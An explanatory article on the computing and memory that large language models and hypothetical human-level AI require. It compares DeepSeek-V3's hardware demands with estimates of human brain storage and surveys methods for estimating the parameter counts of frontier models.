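# The computing needs of human-level AI, and why large models are hard to spread across a network

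## What does a large AI model demand of hardware?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The program's code is short, but what the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which software adjusts while the model trains on text. Storing these numbers and calculating with them requires specialised chips called accelerators. The most common are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

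AI researchers have long asked how much of this hardware a machine as capable as a person would need. Some start from the human brain, while others extrapolate from the largest models that companies run today. Those models are already too big for a single chip, which raises the questions of how quickly the chips sharing a model must exchange data and whether machines connected only by the internet could do so fast enough.

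### Tokens, layers and parameters

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices of parameters and outputs a vector of the same length. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

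DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good worked example because its developers published the design in detail, though stronger models have come out since. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, and its vectors are 7,168 numbers long, a length called the model's width.

During training, a model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. Software compares the predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each parameter. DeepSeek did this with 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips in less than two months. Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the forward calculation and leaves the parameters unchanged. The model can process a user's whole prompt at once. The difficulty is that it must generate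 the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

### Counting the arithmetic

Computation is usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). When a layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

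Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on its input. The preceding layer needs the second result. Each of these two calculations takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the forward pass about 2, for a total of 6. *Transformer Math 101* (2023), a guide from the research group EleutherAI, gives the rule as C = 6PD, where C is the total training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.

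Both rules are approximations. The table that turns tokens into vectors has parameters but needs no arithmetic, and attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. According to Epoch AI, the backward pass usually takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, but the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1 in unusual cases.

The rules also require the right parameter count. A dense model uses all its parameters for each token, while a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of them. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, the feed-forward block consists of 257 smaller blocks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A small routing calculation scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and the eight with the highest scores also process it.

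The published dimensions show how much this saves. Each expert has three matrices between the width of 7,168 and an inner width of 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. All the experts together hold about 656 billion, nearly the whole model, but each token passes through only nine per layer, which hold about 23 billion in total. Each token also uses the roughly 14 billion parameters outside the experts. That makes about 37 billion active parameters, the figure DeepSeek gives, out of 671 billion.

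Running DeepSeek-V3 takes about 74 billion FLOP per token, and training it takes about 222 billion. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as much.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a slightly higher figure for training, about 250 billion FLOP per token. The difference is probably because the rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that depends on text length. For Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the paper gives 2,448 billion and the rule gives 2,430 billion. An error of ten or fifteen per cent hardly matters here, since estimates of what human-level AI needs can differ by factors of ten or more.

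### Four limits

Hardware can run short of more than arithmetic speed. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the maximum speed at which language models can generate text, describes a system by four quantities: its arithmetic speed, its memory capacity, the speed at which chips read that memory, and the delay when chips synchronise with one another. The synchronisation delay is part of a broader limit, the links between chips, which have both a bandwidth (how much data passes per second) and a latency (how long even a tiny message takes to arrive). The table shows DeepSeek-V3's demands under each heading, assuming one byte per parameter for running the model.

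| Limit | Unit | What DeepSeek-V3 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | FLOP/s | 74 billion FLOP per token to run, 222 billion to train |
| Memory capacity | bytes | about 671 GB to run, about 10.7 TB to train |
| Memory bandwidth | bytes per second | about 37 GB read for each token, when serving one user |
| Links between chips | bytes per second, and seconds of delay | vectors sent out and back at 58 layers for every token |

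A system can have plenty of one resource and too little of another. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists NVIDIA's H100 chip at a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one H100 could produce some 13,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3. But to produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read all 37 billion active parameters from memory, which takes 11 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits it to about 90 tokens a second, leaving more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

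Even that assumes the model fits on the chip, which it doesn't. NVIDIA's later B200 chip has 185 GiB of memory (Wojdyla 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*), less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needs.

The standard way to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each block of parameters once and applies it to a whole batch of tokens. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, memory speed is the limit until the batch reaches about 300 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models make such batches harder to assemble because the tokens are split among hundreds of experts. When DeepSeek-V3 generates text in DeepSeek's own service, each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time, and DeepSeek identifies memory access as the bottleneck.

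Simulation supports this. In a test included with *MLSYSIM* (2026), a software tool for modelling AI hardware, a version of Llama small enough for one GPU generated text for one user. Raising memory bandwidth by 10% cut the delay per token by 8.8%, while raising peak FLOP/s by 10% did not change it. Memory bandwidth matters most when serving one user at a time, so the effect would be smaller for a busy service. Still, GPU design has been moving away from what this kind of work needs. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

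Capacity and bandwidth also trade off. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a typical flash storage card holds 4,096 GB, enough for six copies of DeepSeek-V3, but it reads only 4 GB per second, so a single token would take more than nine seconds. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq instead built their processors around SRAM, a very fast but small memory on the chip itself. Language models soon became too large for it, and both companies later had to add slower external memory.

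When a model is spread over several chips, the speed of the links between them matters, because the chips must exchange partial results in the middle of each token's calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for DeepSeek-V3, with one expert on each chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, at 50 GB per second, sending the vectors to the experts and back takes about 121 microseconds per layer. They doubled this to allow for the computation that alternates with it and multiplied by 61 layers, which gives 14.76 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second for each user. Over the links inside one of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, at 900 GB per second, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second, although the model does the same arithmetic in both cases. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has tested the higher figure in practice.

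Their calculation covers only bandwidth. Latency adds a delay that more bandwidth doesn't reduce. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs a message out and a message back, so every token waits for at least 116 messages in sequence. If each message took one millisecond to arrive, the model would write fewer than nine tokens a second. Ma and Patterson argue that latency now matters more than bandwidth for running models, since the messages are small and frequent, whereas the designers of AI supercomputers focused on bandwidth because they had training in mind.

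Training strains different parts of the same hardware. According to Wojdyla, the usual recipe keeps 16 bytes in memory for every parameter: a 16-bit copy of the parameter, a 32-bit copy, the latest adjustment, and running averages of past adjustments. For DeepSeek-V3 that comes to about 10.7 TB, although DeepSeek reduced this by storing the averages in a shorter format. Training also processes many tokens together, so the chips do more arithmetic per read from memory, and the links between chips limit speed more than memory reads do. In DeepSeek's training runs, communication among the experts took about as long as the computation, so the engineers had to design a schedule that overlapped the two.

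Mixture-of-experts models save less than their FLOP count suggests. Their arithmetic scales with the active parameters, but memory has to hold all the parameters, and routing tokens between experts creates traffic that a dense model doesn't have. NVIDIA, which sells the links between chips, says communication increasingly determines how well the training of these models scales. More generally, Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* says that adding chips usually cuts computing time but adds communication, which past some point takes longer than the computation.

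A cluster therefore delivers less than its peak FLOP/s. DeepSeek's main training stage used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is around a third of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers (DeepSeek's H800s are H100s with slower links). DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which has twice the theoretical peak, so the true share of peak is lower. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% of peak when only the number of chips and the training time are public.

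### Two meanings of "human-level"

People who estimate the hardware needed for human-level AI use "human-level" in two senses. It can mean that a machine computes as much as a human brain does, or that it does the tasks people do about as well as they do, however much computation that takes. Performance on a task doesn't depend only on the amount of computation. A pocket calculator beats nearly everyone at long division using a minute fraction of the brain's computation, while a rack of GPUs that matches the brain in FLOP/s does nothing useful without a trained model to run.

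Matching the brain's computation is the easier sense to put a number on, at least in principle. Using that number to estimate how much computation AI needs to match human performance requires assuming that AI software uses computation about as efficiently as the brain does. Even if the number is accurate for the brain, it will be too low for AI if the software is less efficient and too high if the software is more efficient.

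Performance is hard to judge because it requires choosing which tasks to test and which people to compare the model with. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. That is a strong result, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could do anyone's job.

Estimates based on the brain use the first sense. Estimates based on the size and training of existing models use the second, though a few estimates of training requirements use the brain's numbers as a proxy for a model that performs like a person.

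## How much information does a human brain store?

To match a person, a machine would have to store what a person knows. Researchers estimate the brain's storage in two ways, which give very different answers. Counting the physical parts that could hold memories gives tens to hundreds of terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, or GB). Estimating how much people actually remember gives 0.1 to 100 GB. The AI model DeepSeek-V3, at 671 GB, falls between the two ranges.

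### Counting synapses

Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns mainly by strengthening and weakening synapses, though some think gene expression inside neurons also stores memories. If the first view is right, a synapse resembles a parameter in an AI model, because it scales the signal passing through it and changes with learning.

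Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reported estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. He traces the 10¹⁵ figure partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that gave every neuron the thousands of synapses that only some types have. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 100 TB, about 150 times the size of DeepSeek-V3.

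One byte per synapse is a guess, and the real figure might be much lower. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to measure it in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Larger synapses are stronger, so electron microscope images show roughly how strong each synapse is. The team reconstructed 449 synapses in a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. In a few places, the same axon (a neuron's output fibre) formed two synapses on the same dendrite (a branch that receives signals). Both synapses had carried the same signals to the same branch, so the brain's learning process should have given them the same strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecise that process is.

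The block contained ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats contained seven more. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the sizes was 8.3% of their mean. When one axon connected to two different dendrites, it was 39%, no lower than for synapses paired at random.

The largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest. To turn this into bits, Bartol and colleagues calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, given a spread of 8.3% around each. They counted neighbouring sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in the psychology of perception. Each size must then be about 17% larger than the one below. That gives log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26, sizes, and picking one of 26 takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. A threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Until then, according to the Salk Institute's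 *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, researchers had sorted synapses only into small, medium and large, which amounts to about 1.6 bits.

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold about 59 TB. This figure extrapolates from 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain to the whole human brain, though Bartol and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex that also found similar sizes within such pairs. The brain can't read a synapse as precisely as a chip reads a parameter, because synapses often release nothing when a signal arrives and their strength shows only in the average over many signals. If a synapse responds to one signal in ten, it takes about 1,300 signals to bring the variation in that average down to 8.3%, or 22 minutes at one signal per second.

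Brains grow new synapses and remove old ones, so which neurons are connected carries information, as well as how strong each synapse is. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts this information in the same way, with a choice among n possible targets storing up to log₂ n bits. If a synapse could connect to any of the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the choice could store up to 34 bits, seven times as much as the synapse's strength. The real number is lower because a synapse can form only where two neurons come close together.

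*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats such figures as upper bounds that only an observer able to inspect every synapse could reach. A brain has to retrieve memories through the firing of its own neurons. New memories also overwrite old ones when synapses have a limited number of strengths. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that the amount a network can hold then depends on the number of strengths, the number of synapses per neuron, and how sparsely neurons encode each memory. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse leaves out both retrieval and overwriting. The psychologist Paul Reber made a similar point about the Bartol result in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, that nobody yet knows how to get from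 the strength of synapses to something as complex as memory.

People have been misled before by counting the brain's hardware. Merkle recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's storage at 10²⁰ bits, more than 12 million TB, by adding up all the nerve impulses in a lifetime.

### Measuring what people remember

Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, based his estimate on memory experiments rather than on synapses. Participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help.

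According to Merkle, Landauer often compared the scores of people who had studied the material with those of people who had never seen it, to exclude answers that an intelligent person could guess. He then converted the difference into bits. Someone who always gets a two-way choice right shows one bit of memory per question, and someone who is right half the time shows none. He divided the bits by the time spent studying and found that people stored close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

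Two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 2.9 billion bits, or 370 MB. Landauer estimated the total in several ways, some of which allowed for forgetting, and his estimates centred on about 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. That is about one bit per 100,000 synapses.

Merkle thought the estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten for what it covers, but it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also counts only the memory needed to pass the tests. A person who correctly picks which of two photographs they have seen before shows one bit of memory, but may remember much more about the photograph.

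Landauer didn't think his figure measured the brain's capacity. He speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories need. After *Cognitive Science* published a response to his paper, he replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

### An estimate from language models

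Byrnes reaches a higher figure by comparing people with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. He assumes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of information GPT-3 also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 takes up 700 GB with 32-bit parameters, and he guesses that it would compress to 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that it holds about 100 times as much of this information as any person does. A person would then need about 1 GB for it, and the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

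As a check, Byrnes notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB. That rate seems rather high to him, and it is 50 times Landauer's.

The estimate depends mostly on the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that this guess is badly wrong. One reader objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Extending the estimate from language to the rest of the cortex is also uncertain. Byrnes defends this step by pointing out that models for speech recognition, image analysis and robot control would each compress to less than a gigabyte. But he claims only that these models do their tasks decently, and a model that controls a robot arm decently may store much less than a person knows about how to move.

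If 10 GB is right, the brain uses more than a thousand synapses for each bit. Byrnes has a clear explanation for this only in the visual cortex, which he puts at 18% of the neocortex. Its first stage, the primary visual cortex, consists of hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling one patch of the visual field. Each column apparently has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas an image-recognition program learns this once and applies the same parameters across the whole image.

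He suggests that synapses in the rest of the cortex both store information and do calculations. If a thousand calculations need the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to supply it, whereas a chip can store one copy and read it a thousand times. Some synapses may also act in groups. In one model of the cortex, about ten neighbouring synapses have to fire together to have any effect, which would cut the number of independent connections tenfold.

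Byrnes revised his estimate in June 2024 after another commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At about a megabyte per book, that is 9 GB of plain text. Byrnes estimates it would compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which compress badly. Byrnes now says people store up to about 100 GB.

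Peek's case is even stronger evidence against reading Landauer's rate as a limit on the brain. Spread over 50 years of waking hours, 3 GB comes to about 23 bits per second, more than ten times the rate in the experiments. But Peek's brain was unusual, and most people probably remember far less. Zarncke thought that Peek drew few connections between the things he had memorised.

| Basis of the estimate | Storage | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 (671 GB) |
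|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each | 100 TB | 150 times as much |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 59 TB | 88 times as much |
| Byrnes, revised in 2024 | up to 100 GB | about a seventh |
| Byrnes, 2023 | up to 10 GB | about 1/70 |
| Landauer's memory experiments | about 0.125 GB | about 1/5,400 |

The comparison treats the model's size as its capacity, although nobody knows how much of that space DeepSeek-V3 fills with useful knowledge.

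### Does compact storage cost more computation?

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, read a draft of Byrnes's post and later argued with him in the comments. He accepts that the brain's information might compress to far less than 100 TB, but objects that a machine running the compressed version would have to do much more arithmetic.

Cannell gives the example of a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can store one very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A large lookup table takes far more memory but finds what is there in a few steps. Cannell believes that circuits in general have this trade-off between memory and computation, and that the balance differs between the brain and language models. In his view, the part of the cortex that handles language computes much the same thing as a language model, but with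 a larger, sparser circuit that uses only a few of its connections at a time.

If so, counting the compressed information would give the wrong size for a machine that has to think at human speed. DeepSeek-V3 is a modest example of this trade, with 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token.

Byrnes answered that if the brain's extra synapses saved computation, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he considers a generous upper bound, and that a tenth of this goes to language and concepts. A thought lasting 0.3 seconds would then use about 3 trillion FLOP. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which he treated as roughly equivalent to one thought, uses about 300 billion FLOP. By these estimates, GPT-3 is about ten times as efficient as the brain.

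The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 1 trillion FLOP for GPT-3, which reduces the advantage from a factor of ten to about three. Cannell put GPT-3 at about 800 billion and the language cortex at 300 billion to 3 trillion, and concluded that they use roughly the same amount. Even a tie supports Byrnes to some extent, because he only needs to show that the brain's many synapses don't greatly reduce the arithmetic it has to do. But the comparison works only if a pass through GPT-3 and 0.3 seconds of human thought accomplish similar things, and neither Byrnes nor Cannell has a way to measure that.

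Cannell also doubted that GPT-3 could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people are ahead mostly because they can work out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to how the brain learns rather than to how much it has stored. He concedes that some of this ability may be stored information, such as general lessons about how to learn.

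They also disagreed about how much of its memory a machine must read. Cannell calculated that a chip running a circuit of 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 100 TB per second, a hundred times what a high-end gaming GPU could read in 2023. Byrnes thinks most of a person's memories are inactive at any moment. You may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from your schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that your brain doesn't search all its memories each time you look at something.

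### Why learning may need spare capacity

By the end of the exchange, Cannell was arguing that the brain's extra synapses mainly let it learn from less experience. GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person encounters. In Cannell's view, a larger network does more computation on each example and so learns more from it. The brain can add synapses easily but has only a short lifetime to learn in, while AI companies have had plenty of text and too little fast memory, so they have trained smaller models on more data. Byrnes called this argument coherent but thought it mostly wrong.

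His second correction in 2024 moved him some way towards it. He said he had been careless about the difference between how much useful information a system stores and how much it could store. A model with 100 billion parameters that starts from random values and is trained on a single token has a huge capacity but stores almost no useful information.

A learner can use the empty space, though. Byrnes now thinks a small part of the cortex holds the model of the world a person believes and acts on. The rest keeps track of a huge number of other hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. A system with room only for its current beliefs would have nowhere to accumulate that evidence. Byrnes thinks this explains why AI developers usually get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. They can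 shrink it by storing its parameters less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Once learning is over, developers can discard the unsuccessful hypotheses, which are then just noise.

The brain may also have spare synapses because synapses fail at random and neurons die, so it needs redundancy that a computer doesn't. In the original discussion, Byrnes found it implausible that a thousandfold surplus could serve only to help the brain learn from less data. He also suspected that software able to compress a network a thousandfold could train it in compressed form.

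A commenter called hold_my_fish raised a difficulty with that, based on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how an infinitely large network would learn. A computer can do the calculation without infinite memory, but the time it takes grows with the square of the number of training examples, so saving memory this way takes too much computation to be practical for large datasets.

A human-level model could therefore be much larger while it is learning than afterward. If it needed as many parameters as the brain has synapses, training it would take about 1,600 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 150 times what DeepSeek-V3 needs. If all its useful knowledge then fitted into Byrnes's 100 GB, the trained model would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3. That would require compressing the parameters a thousandfold, from 100 TB at one byte each, whereas Byrnes assumes sevenfold compression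 for GPT-3.

A model that keeps learning while people use it couldn't discard its spare capacity when training ended. Byrnes expects any powerful human-level system to learn continually, but he guesses that updating all its hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the signals passing through synapses. For the rest, the system could use a much smaller compressed copy of its current beliefs. He has no measurement to support the 1%. If the true share is much higher, a machine that learns as people do may have to keep close to the brain's full capacity in memory and read it often.

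## How many parameters do the most capable models have?

DeepSeek-V3 is a medium-sized model by 2026 standards. The largest models with published sizes have two to four times as many parameters. They are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's successor to that model, which comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page about an updated version from August, lists 1.65 trillion for Pro. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's *Kimi K3*. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 and billed K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion class. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six smaller models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University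 of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 375 billion | 23 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion |

Estimating these numbers from outside is error-prone even when part of the design is public. An early article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, half the true figure. It also reported that each token uses 16 of 896 experts, and 16/896 of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion. The estimate probably counted all the parameters as belonging to experts, and so didn't account for attention and the other parts that every token passes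 through.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Outsiders usually infer them from how fast a model writes and how much the company charges, but speed and price also depend on the company's chips, how many users it serves at once, and its profit margin.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate a model's size from what it knows. He reasons that a model can work out some answers, such as the solution to an equation it has never seen, but has to remember others, such as the year in which a small museum opened. It can guess that the museum opened some time in the last 500 years or so, but picking the right year takes about 9 more bits (log₂ 500), which the model must have stored in its parameters.

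Each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. Li cites Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025), who trained models on made-up facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025), who found about 3.6. At these rates, storing a founding year takes roughly three to five parameters. At 3.6 bits each, a model that has stored F bits of facts must have at least F/3.6 parameters, so the facts it can recall put a lower limit on its size.

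Nobody can count every fact stored in a model, so Li tested models on 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but it couldn't write the hard ones because a model can only write questions about facts it has stored. Li based the hard questions on the open database Wikidata, which supplied facts such as when an institution was founded, and on academic records of little-known computer scientists. To get full marks on a scientist, a model had to name the right field and a paper, system, institution or co-author.

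Li sorted the questions into seven levels using six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to level 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Level 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these often had ambiguous answers.

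A model's score is its average share of correct answers across the seven levels. Li scored 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line to the results:

A = α log₁₀ N + β

Here A is the score, N is the number of parameters in billions, and α and β are constants. Li found α = 0.159, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate a closed model's size, Li solves the equation for N, which gives N = 10^((A − β)/α). One extra point in the score raises the estimate by about 16%, and ten extra points multiply it by more than four.

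To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated that model's size. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three of the true size. Some were far off, such as an NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters that was estimated at about 490 billion. Li therefore gives each closed model a 90% band that extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the central estimate.

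| Model | Score | Estimated size | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

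If the central estimates are right, GPT-5.5 is less than twice the size of Kimi K3. At the low end of its estimated range, it would be slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These are estimates of total parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores and active size only 41%, which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. The gap is partly a statistical effect, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that narrow range limits how much of the variation active size can explain.

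### How far to trust the estimates

The last row of the table is almost certainly wrong. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't believe the models shrank, because the later ones decline to answer far more often when they are unsure, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing. This effect can be large. Among earlier Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the level 5 questions and scored 21.5 points lower overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused 15%. Li treats estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds, though nobody can directly measure whether a model knows an answer that it refuses to give.

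The paper is also a single-author preprint. Li has said that his AI agent and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, produced the first version in about four days and that nobody reviewed it before he posted it. That version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters.

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan re-ran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. The original analysis subtracted marks for wrong answers, and small models guess so often that their scores on the harder levels should have been negative. The paper said it left negative scores alone, but the code raised them to zero. This inflated the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so a modest lead in score implied a huge lead in size. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. With both problems fixed, the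 estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They didn't believe that figure either, and offered it as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices.

Li replied with a list of other defensible settings, which put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The 4.7 trillion estimate comes from his revised paper, which no longer subtracts marks for wrong answers and removes 89 ambiguous questions. The estimate's threefold band reflects how far models scatter around the line under one scoring rule. Choosing a different rule can move an estimate by another factor of two or three.

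The line is also least certain at the largest sizes, where it matters most, because its only data points at a trillion parameters or more are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's earlier one-trillion-parameter models. Adding Kimi K3 would test it at almost twice the size. Even then, the line assumes that closed models have learned from roughly the same mix of text as open ones. A model trained heavily on obscure facts would look bigger than it is, and one that relied on synthetic data and practice problems would look smaller.

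So the largest closed models probably have between one and fifteen trillion parameters, but the estimates support little more than that. They also leave out newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reasoning improves faster than knowledge

Li's other main finding is that open-weight models of the same size gained only 0.13 percentage points a month on the test of obscure facts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is based on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and doesn't depend on guessing any closed model's size. Xiao and colleagues (2024) had proposed the Densing Law, that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every three to four months. If that applied to obscure facts, the gain should have been about 1.3 points a month.

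Sturgeon and Chan tested the robustness of this result in the first version of the paper. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed the models that had set the levels, and scored the test with and without the floor at zero. The trend stayed close to zero each time.

Scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over the same period. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, open models of a given size gained about two points a month. Some of that gain may come from test questions leaking into training data, a common problem with well-known tests, and some from developers using more computation to train small models. Sturgeon and Chan point out that the Densing Law counts only parameters, and they doubt the statistics behind its exact rate.

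DeepSeek's two V4 models offer a cleaner comparison, since the company trained both on similar amounts of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Pro has nearly six times as many parameters as Flash. With both models thinking for as long as they are allowed, Pro scored 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and Flash scored 34.1%. On GPQA Diamond, Pro scored 90.1% and Flash 88.1%. Letting Flash think before answering raised its GPQA Diamond score from 71.2% to 88.1%, a much bigger gain than the extra parameters gave.

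Reasoning also seems to need few active parameters. Two of the *K2-Horizon* models have almost the same total size and were trained on the same data, but one is dense and uses about 32 billion parameters per token, while the other uses fewer than 5 billion. The second matched the first or came within a few points of it on every benchmark.

### How small could a human-level system be?

If reasoning keeps fitting into fewer parameters and facts don't, the size of a human-level system will depend mostly on how many facts it has to memorize. People know very few of the facts Li asks about, such as the research field of a scientist with 30 citations, and nobody would call them unintelligent for that.

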